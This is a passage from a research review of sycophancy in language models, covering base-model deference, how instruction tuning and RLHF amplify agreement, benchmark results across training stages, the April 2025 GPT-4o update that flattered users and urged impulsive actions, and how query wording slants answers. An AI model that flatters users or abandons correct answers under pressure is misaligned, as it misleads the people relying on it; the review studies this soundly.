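The jump in *S* in OLMo-3 had two causes. The reported rates imply that the model flipped its verdict more often after an opposing opinion, up from about 70 to 91 per cent, and less often after the neutral remark, down from 46 to about 32 per cent. So some of the increase came from the model getting better at keeping its verdict when nobody objected. Deference to an opinion in the user's first message hardly moved, having already reached about 0.33 on the same scale as δ. The change was mostly in how the model handled a conversation in which the assistant had already spoken.

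Results from OLMo-3 also qualify the finding that base models resist bare objections. At step 2,000 of mid-training, bare objections had no extra effect, but by step 4,000 they raised the flip rate by 17 percentage points. Yao and colleagues used the older OLMo-2 and had to leave its base model out of this part of their study.

### The objective or the text

All these models are pretrained to predict the next token, but some yield to users' opinions almost from the start of pretraining, while others hardly do so until they are trained as assistants. The models also differed when Huang and Cai repeated the test with 240 true and false claims. Opposing opinions made OLMo-3's base model reverse its verdict 39 percentage points more often, compared with 6 points for Llama 3.1's base model, which is about the same size. If next-token prediction alone produced this behaviour, the models should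 not differ so much.

Models from different companies also differ in design, size and length of training, any of which could explain why some defer to users more than others. The change within OLMo-3 is stronger evidence that the training text matters, because the model kept its size and next-token objective and its behaviour still changed within 2,000 steps of receiving a new mix of text. This fits the previous section's arithmetic, in which the amount of deference depends on the training text.

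The obvious possible source of this agreement is examples of instructions and replies in the pretraining text, because the assistant in them usually goes along with what the user wants. Results for Qwen2.5 offer some support. It was the only base model that flipped readily in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, even more often than its assistant version, and it was also the exception when Yao and colleagues tested bare objections. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, but the comparison in their study can't test whether this made the difference.

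Apertus is a problem for this explanation because its pretraining text also included instruction-style material, yet the model yielded little until instruction tuning. Perhaps the material was too small a share of the text, or consisted of tasks with no opinions to agree with. K2-Horizon is difficult to explain for a different reason: Huang and Cai don't identify anything in its early text that would account for yielding so soon. They say that text, training length and other conditions changed together, and that they have located the changes but not isolated a cause.

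Growing ability could also explain part of the pattern, because a model can't follow an opinion if it can't match that opinion to one of the options. Wei and colleagues suggested this explanation for small PaLM models. Huang and Cai guarded against the problem by marking checkpoints that failed a comprehension test. In OLMo-3, deference to a user's first message was already strong before mid-training, so the model could evidently connect opinions with verdicts by then.

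A proper test would continue training several copies of one checkpoint on mixes that differ only in their instruction examples, then compare how much each copy agrees with users. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that the training text affects how much a model agrees, but it is too early to say which text has this effect.

A base model's tendency to yield also does little to predict which questions its assistant will yield on. Different developers built Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant from the same Llama 3.1 base, but on the peanut story an opposing opinion raised the flip rate from 12 to 94 per cent in Hermes-3 and only from 49 to 60 per cent in Meta's model. Huang and Cai tried to predict each released model's pattern across all the accounts from that of its base. After they allowed for how readily the base dropped each verdict without pressure, adding the base's response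 to pressure removed a median of only 3 per cent of the remaining error.

### From single letters to written answers

All of this evidence on gaps, pushes and planted verdicts was measured on a single letter or word. Yao and colleagues found that, for nearly every model, the letter with the highest probability was the one the model would go on to write in at least 98.5 per cent of cases. Huang and Cai found a looser match between probabilities and written replies in some base models. The timing of the jump in OLMo-3 also depends on the format. The jump appears when plain labels mark the speakers, but early checkpoints fail the comprehension test in the model's official chat format.

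Most of the models are also small by current standards. Yao and colleagues extended part of their study to base models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, and found that a user's suggestion swayed these about as much as the small ones. This suggests that size alone doesn't remove deference on factual questions, but it also doesn't show the steep rise in deference with size that Wei and colleagues saw with opinions. None of these tests let a model reason at length before answering.

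The greatest limitation for the agreement conjecture is that the models choose between set options instead of writing full answers. Sharma, Liao and Xiao were concerned with the information a person receives, and someone who asks about student debt expects several paragraphs. A base model could pick the option that matches the user's opinion and still cover both sides in a longer answer, or pick the opposite option and then mention only facts the user would welcome. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to give base models the same question from supporters and opponents and compare the arguments in the full answers.

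## What instruction tuning and preference training add

In the open models that researchers have followed through training, instruction tuning often increased sycophancy more than preference training did, and preference training sometimes reduced it. The usual explanation for sycophancy in chatbots is preference training. People tend to like replies that match their views, so a model trained on their choices learns to agree with them. Experiments support parts of this explanation.

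### Whether raters reward agreement

In preference training, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two replies raters will prefer. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

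P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>)

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two replies compare on feature *i*, and α<sub>i</sub> is that feature's weight. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices. The effect was small, though, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

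The team also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Better writing probably explains part of that margin, because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

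Training against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to praise an argument because the user liked it, and more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer such mistakes and followed users' suggested answers less often. Sharma, Tong and colleagues also noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

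Newer work makes the raters' bias toward agreement look narrower. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing was right. Some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference for correct answers.

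### How training can amplify a preference

A modest bias among raters can still have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the standard aim of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it started. Let π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) be the original probability of reply *y*, π(*y*) the new probability and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to maximise

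average *r*(*y*) − β × KL(π, π<sub>0</sub>)

The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions that appears in the next-token loss. A small β makes it cheap to move away from the original model. The solution is

π(*y*) ∝ π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) × e<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup>

To see why, rearrange the objective. It equals a constant minus β times the divergence of π from this reweighted distribution, so it is highest when the two match. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of this quantity, so a β of 0.5 here is 2 in their paper.)

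Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time, the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than for correcting the claim, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, so agreement rises from 50 to 88 per cent. In the usual reward model, a reward difference of 1 means raters choose the agreeing reply σ(1), or 73 per cent, of the time. The trained model would therefore agree more often than raters prefer it to.

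The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Agreement before training | After, β = 2 | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% |

If a model almost never endorses a user's false claim before preference training, the training has few agreeing replies to reinforce. A reward biased toward agreement does the most damage where the model initially gave mixed answers.

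Real replies vary in quality, so agreeing replies will not all get the same reward. Shapira and colleagues show that agreement rises exactly when the average of e<sup>*r*/β</sup> is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones. Under light training (large β), this is roughly a comparison of the two average rewards. Under heavier training (small β), a few very highly rated replies can determine the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0 and the tenth, a charming one, gets 3. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. With β at 2, agreement falls from 50 to 45 per cent, but with β at 0.5 it rises to 85 per cent, nearly all of it from the charming reply.

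In this theory, the bias is towards whatever the user believes, so collecting comparisons from both sides of a debate wouldn't remove it. Raters might reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates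 grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward favoured it and decreased on the others. This supports the idea that selecting for reward can make a model more agreeable, although on most prompts the reward favoured correcting the user.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false claim:

λ = max(0, β log(*m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>))

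where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the averages of e<sup>*r*/β</sup> for agreeing and correcting replies. In the first example λ is 0.5 × log e<sup>2</sup> = 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 50 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model, measured by KL divergence, that stops agreement from rising. It does nothing about agreement the model already had. They have not tested the correction in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false claims. For a question such as student debt forgiveness, where neither side's opinion is simply false, the penalty as they define it would never apply.

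### Three model families, stage by stage

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic during it. Yang and colleagues tested this in three model families whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). All three learned from preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

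The researchers used three benchmarks. The first, *SycEval*, by Fanous and colleagues, tests whether a model abandons correct answers, in this case to questions in mathematics and medicine, when it is told that a particular wrong answer is right. This rebuttal may be a bare assertion, or it may include a claim of expertise, an invented justification or a citation of an invented paper. The second is the opinion test of Perez and colleagues, on which a neutral model would score 50 per cent.

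*ELEPHANT*, by Cheng and colleagues, studies personal advice and does not need questions with correct answers. A judge model checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation. The prompts include open-ended requests for advice, statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. *ELEPHANT* uses posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault.

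| Benchmark | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
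| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the instruction-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The score fell in four others and stayed the same in one.

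The 92 per cent figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, because a neutral model would score 50. If only the points above 50 are counted, instruction tuning brought Tülu 3 to 83 per cent of its later level. Preference training then added 7.2 points, compared with 12.7 from instruction tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check. It is hard to see why that stage would teach a model to agree with its user's politics.

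The ELEPHANT averages also combine larger changes in opposite directions. After preference training, 88 per cent of OLMo 3's replies to the Reddit posts validated the writer, up from 74 per cent, and 84 per cent avoided direct guidance, up from 66 per cent. But the share that accepted the writer's framing fell from 88 to 71 per cent. Preference training therefore changed the tone of the replies at least as much as their agreement with the writer.

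Of the three tests, the opinion test is the most relevant to the information people receive about contested issues. If the final scores of 92 to 94 per cent hold for users on both sides of an issue, the user's opinion shifts the chance of a given answer by 83 to 87 percentage points, about twice as much as in the base models. This overstates the effect in practice, because the test offers only two options and Yang and colleagues discarded replies that took no clear side, which would have excluded a balanced discussion of student debt.

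The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated answers matching the user's opinion from answers opposing it, then measured how strongly each training example pointed that way. Instruction and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all used for instruction tuning. In OLMo 3, however, pushing the activations further along the direction barely increased sycophancy, so the measure may be a poor guide to what that model learned. Preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, which is consistent with the usual explanation.

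Yang and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem for their conclusion. Other companies' assistants wrote many of the instruction examples, and those assistants had already been through preference training. These models could therefore have learned raters' preference for agreement indirectly, from examples that no rater had compared.

### Why the base models gave way so often

The base models' SycEval scores, from 59 to 78 per cent, are compatible with the finding of Yao and colleagues that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects without naming another answer. Every SycEval rebuttal does name one, which was enough to make the Llama 3.1 base model switch about half the time. Tülu 3's developers started from that model, which scored 59 per cent on SycEval.

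Two of the four kinds of rebuttal also include invented evidence, which a good text predictor might reasonably use as a clue. Half of all the rebuttals come before the question, so the score mixes deference with capitulation. In the other half, Yang and colleagues ended the base models' prompts with "Revised Answer:". A revised answer usually follows such a label, so the prompt itself strongly encouraged a model trained only to continue text to change its answer, whether or not it tended to side with users.

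### Preference pairs with no flattery in them

Preference training raised OLMo 3's SycEval score by only 3.3 points. Blank and colleagues, who used challenges that named no alternative, found that the model's capitulation rate rose from 12 to 32 per cent at the same stage. The SycEval increase may have been smaller because the instruction-tuned model already gave up 60.5 per cent of its correct answers on that test, leaving less room for a rise.

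A visible preference for agreement in the training data was not the cause. Blank and colleagues had a judge model score every pair in the preference data and found agreement in 5.9 per cent of preferred replies and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6 per cent of the time. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly accepted the correction.

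How often the trained models capitulated depended on which models had written the replies. In about half the pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B capitulates 22.5 times as often as the smaller model. Training on these pairs alone produced a capitulation rate of 35 per cent. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' capitulation rates accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates.

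The training method also mattered, since ordinary instruction tuning on the preferred replies produced less than half the increase. This suggests that OLMo 3 learned mainly from the contrast between the two writers. Removing as many as 60,000 suspicious examples did not help. A follow-up, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removed 30,000 pairs by a different method and reduced the behaviour only slightly. It is still unclear what in the replies transmits the tendency. Larger models usually give in more, so two writers that differ in sycophancy also differ in general ability, and the correlation across pairings can't fully separate the two.

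Preference training does not always have this effect. Tülu 3's developers drew replies from a varied pool of models and had one of OpenAI's GPT models judge them. Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3 capitulated slightly less after this training, which is consistent with its SycEval score and with Yao and colleagues' results for a bare objection. But when Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the two Qwen models, its capitulation more than doubled.

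### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot involved signals from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations,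 and OpenAI saw some cases where memory made sycophancy worse.

This resembles the situation in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since the person who presses the button usually wrote the prompt. It isn't a clean test of it, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

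OpenAI missed the problem partly because its checks relied on similar evidence. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, it could see the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

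OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user comparisons looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. The episode is strong evidence that user approval can push a widely used model towards flattery. OpenAI did not publish measurements of whether the update also changed the facts or arguments that people received.

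### Scores for newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o on the company's own test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a listing of benchmark results, gives scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), one person's published check of company claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on Petri, an Anthropic test set. The two companies used different tests, so these results can't be used to compare their models with each other.

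They also describe models from 2025, which both companies have since replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The alignment improvements listed in the card's overview concern respecting security boundaries and the limits of a task. These results don't measure sycophancy, since a model can stay within those limits and still tell a user that her opinion on student debt is right.

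## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

A model with no tendency to agree with people can still give them answers that match their opinions, because those opinions influence how they word their questions. Someone who favours forgiving student debt might type "benefits of student debt forgiveness", while an opponent types "why student debt forgiveness is unfair". Each has asked for one side of the debate, and a system designed to give relevant answers will supply that side even though neither person has stated a view for it to defer to.

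Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this idea in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The effect occurs only if people's beliefs influence how they word a search and that wording then changes what they believe.

### How much beliefs slant a search

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the impact of nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated every term on a seven-point scale, which for caffeine ran from health risks to health benefits. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way or the other. People with more favourable beliefs tended to write more favourable terms, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. When another 713 people chose a food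 or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

These correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that beliefs can account for about 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in search terms. Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* reported instead that ninety per cent of people phrase searches in ways that reinforce their beliefs. That number may be a garbled version of a result from the food study, in which 8 per cent of people said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed and about nine in ten did not.

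The slant seems mostly unintentional. Leaving out the people who wanted confirmation lowered the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.31. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that people bring preconceptions to a search and can build them into the question without meaning to.

There is also some evidence of slanted searches outside experiments. Of the 73 most common caffeine searches on Google, 26 per cent were slanted. After the 2020 US presidential election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases about Biden (a correlation of 0.53). That comparison uses state averages, so it can't show how closely individuals' searches matched their expectations.

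### What opposite wordings do to beliefs

To test whether wording changes beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly gave people one of two opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". They searched Google with that term, then rated their opinion. Random assignment makes the two groups' earlier beliefs similar on average, so any difference afterwards should come from the search.

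In a further study, 774 participants each read an answer that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had given to one of the same search terms. They didn't chat with it themselves.

The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average beliefs divided by the typical spread of beliefs within a group. At a *d* of 0.5, the average person in one group holds a more favourable view than about 69 per cent of the other group.

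| Topic | Terms with a slant | Correlation of belief and term | Effect on Google (*d*) | Effect with ChatGPT (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | unclear |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
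| A food or drink of the person's choice | not reported | 0.34 | about 0.35 | not tested |

Two of the published effect sizes are wrong or doubtful. For caffeine and ChatGPT, the paper reports a *d* of 0.1 and a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the wording had no effect. With about 194 people per topic, a *d* of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.49, and a p-value below 0.001 would need a *d* of roughly 0.48 or more, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint. For the food study, the paper reports a *d* of 1.97, but its test result implies about 0.35. The larger number is close to the standard deviation of the ratings, which may have been printed in its place.

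For the three topics that can be compared, ChatGPT's answers had about the same effect as Google on beliefs about gas prices, a larger effect on beliefs about crime rates and a much smaller one on beliefs about nuclear energy. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each study, but it does not suggest that a written answer removes the effect of a slanted query. ChatGPT's answers also acknowledged the opposing view, though this evidently did not cancel out the rest of the answer. After listing the benefits of caffeine, for example, ChatGPT warned that too much could cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

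The assigned search terms themselves don't seem to have caused the difference. In a check with 251 people, everyone saw the same balanced results but believed they came from a search for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both. Afterwards, the three groups' beliefs did not differ. The effect can also influence behaviour. In a study of Dutch students, 52 per cent of those who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who searched for its risks.

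These experiments gave everyone a slanted search term, but most people don't write one. A study of 751 people gives a better idea of the effect in ordinary use. Everyone rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of prior belief was associated with an extra 0.64 points after the search in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The slant of people's own terms accounted for about 0.045 of the 0.64. By either comparison, wording explains only a small part of why people's beliefs after the search resembled their earlier ones.

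A slanted search can also turn up information that contradicts the searcher. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment on misinformation about South Korea and Koreans living in Japan. Searching online reduced false beliefs on average, whatever goal the researchers gave people. False beliefs fell most among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it, possibly because a search for a well-known false claim brings up pages debunking it. Leung and Urminsky expect their effect only where opposite wordings produce different information and people are willing to change their minds. They chose caffeine for many of their studies partly because people's views on it are easy to change, so the results may not apply to divisive political issues.

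### Broadening the search or the answer

People did little to correct the slant themselves. When Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to search a second time, these participants' final beliefs were tied to their earlier ones at least as closely as they were for people who had searched once.

Asking people to consider the opposite search term helped somewhat. The researchers gave 431 people a search term about either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and asked half of them beforehand how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs. The question roughly halved the gap between the two search terms, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on the seven-point scale. That is a substantial reduction for a single question, but it requires people to stop and think before every search.

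A search engine can change its results without the user doing anything. In one study, 770 people used a custom search engine to learn how thinking abilities change with age. Some saw Google's results for their own search term. For others, the engine substituted a mixture of positive and negative results without their knowledge. Those who saw the mixture had a more positive view of ageing afterwards, averaging 3.88 compared with 3.28 for the other group.

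The researchers then did the same with ChatGPT. They instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer to each person's question, and another to give a balanced answer covering several perspectives, both with a limit of about 250 words. Among 793 people, the balanced version again produced more positive beliefs about ageing, with an average score of 3.98, against 3.40 for the other version. People rated the two versions as about equally useful and relevant.

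These averages show that a short instruction to a chatbot can change what people conclude, but not whether their conclusions were more accurate. They also don't show that prior beliefs mattered less, since everyone's view could have moved up by the same amount. The caffeine study with the imposed search term is better evidence on prior beliefs, and the reduction in their influence there was small.

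An answer engine could also broaden the query before searching. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's Bing, by then using GPT-4, sometimes did this, for example by turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But when they repeated their caffeine experiment on Bing, they found the narrow search effect again.

### What answer engines return

Researchers have also examined the answers themselves, without measuring anyone's beliefs. *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (Li and Sinnamon, 2024) reports an early audit of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity. Every day for a week in June 2023, Li and Sinnamon typed 48 real search queries into the three systems. The queries were about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media, and ranged from "vaccination benefits" to "why alternative energy is bad". Li and Sinnamon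 used software to score the emotional tone of each query and answer from −1 to +1, and found that more positive queries tended to get more positive answers (a correlation of 0.46).

Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a list of the benefits of vaccination will sound positive whoever writes it. Li and Sinnamon therefore also read the answers from Bing Chat and Perplexity, and judged that about 81 per cent supported the viewpoint in the query. Between 10 and 12 per cent opposed it, mostly when the query contradicted established facts, as "climate change is not caused by humans" does. Support isn't always a fault, since an answer that agrees with the query "renewable energy is important" may be right.

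A fairer test keeps the subject the same and changes only the slant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, did this with questions about pregnancy and baby care. They studied AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers asked each question three ways, for example "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" For 118 questions, all three versions produced an overview. Two people judged whether the answers were mainly positive, mainly negative or balanced, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between the slant of a question and the slant of its answer.

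The result is less conclusive than it sounds. The p-value was 0.08, not far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the test didn't account for the answers coming in matched sets of three, which made a small effect harder to detect. The questions were also only mildly slanted, since asking whether something is unsafe invites a yes or a no, whereas a query like "caffeine health risks" asks only for risks. They were also medical questions, on which Google has a strong reason to give everyone the same advice. The study is good evidence that a slight slant in a question doesn't always carry over into the answer, but we can't conclude much from it about heavily slanted requests or political debates.

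In August 2025, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues gave a range of answer engines 168 questions on contested issues for *DeepTRACE* (2025). Many of the questions were heavily slanted towards one side, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. A language model classified each statement in the answers as for, against or neutral towards the question's slant. The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

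By this measure, 69.7 per cent of answers from GPT-5 with web search were one-sided. *Deep research* modes, which run many searches and write a long report, also gave mostly one-sided answers. The rate was 54.7 per cent for GPT-5's version, 63.1 per cent for Perplexity's, 80.1 per cent for Gemini's and 94.8 per cent for the equivalent mode of Microsoft's Copilot. GPT-5's reports averaged more than 140 statements, yet over half of the reports had no statement supporting one of the two sides.

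The measure can err in both directions. It counts an answer as one-sided if it contains only neutral statements or argues only against the question's premise, so a high score does not prove that a system sided with the person asking. But one brief caveat is enough to make an answer two-sided. The ChatGPT answers in the experiment by Leung and Urminsky would probably have counted as two-sided, even though they shifted people's beliefs.

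Venkit and colleagues give one pair of examples that shows which way the answer shifts with the wording. Asked "why should we ban bottled water?", GPT-5's deep research mode made the case for a ban. When they added "not" to the question, it made the case against one. They describe this as sycophantic, but a person who asks for reasons to ban bottled water has requested one side, and a helpful librarian might also provide only that side. Either way, the answer is consonant for a user who already supports a ban but would be dissonant for a debater preparing to argue against her own opinion.

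Some debate questions have no slant in their wording for a system to follow. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) included 1,000 debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?", in a comparison of Google's services in December 2025. On these questions, 33.4 per cent of AI Overviews began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6 per cent of answers from the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of these answers may have gone on to cover both sides. The figures measure how often the systems take a position, not how often they agree with the person asking.

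Grossman and colleagues also found that trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark, affect the sources Google's overviews use. On a scale where 1 means identical ranked lists of sources, the overlap between the original and edited queries averaged 0.49, compared with 0.69 when exactly the same query was repeated. Anyone comparing answers to two slanted questions therefore needs to know how much the answers vary when the slant stays the same, which a single pair of examples, such as the one about bottled water, can't show.

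### Asking a question or stating a view

People also type opinions into chatbots without asking anything. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating an opinion draws more sycophancy than asking a question on the same subject. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, started with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, none of which has a clear answer. One was whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), in positive and negative forms. Some versions attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I".

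GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two models then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on five features, including flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, for a maximum total score of 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other prompts scored higher. The researchers' statistical model estimates how each type of prompt changes the odds of a higher score. Compared with a question, their estimates imply that:

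- a plain statement multiplied the odds by about 16
- a belief multiplied them by about 38
- a conviction multiplied them by about 43.

Most of the increase came from making a claim at all, and expressing conviction instead of belief added little. Saying "I" instead of "the user" raised the odds by about a quarter. These ratios look dramatic partly because questions scored so low. Scores were low overall, with a median of 1 out of 15.

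A more basic problem with comparing questions and statements in this way is that several of the graded features concern how a reply treats the user's opinion, and a person who only asks a question hasn't given one. The near-zero scores for questions are therefore partly a result of the grading. The differences among statements, beliefs and convictions are more informative because all of these prompts contain a claim.

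The scores also don't measure how much the information in the replies changed. Dubois and colleagues could have tested this with their prompts, which included a positive and a negative form of each claim. They averaged the sycophancy scores but didn't compare the arguments in the two sets of replies.

In a test of ways to reduce sycophancy, a separate model turned the user's statement into a question and passed only the question to the model that replied. This lowered the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 81 per cent, compared with a control prompt that repeated the user's words. When one model both rewrote the statement as a question and answered it, the odds fell by about 62 per cent. Telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" lowered them by about 46 per cent, and changing "I" to "the user" lowered them by about 21 per cent.

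The separate model probably worked best because the model writing the reply received no sign that the user held an opinion. This also means it can't correct the user directly. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting could change what a person meant, especially in conversations about mental health, and that some people want reassurance. They tested only single replies to artificial prompts, so the benefit may be smaller in long conversations where a user's views come out gradually.

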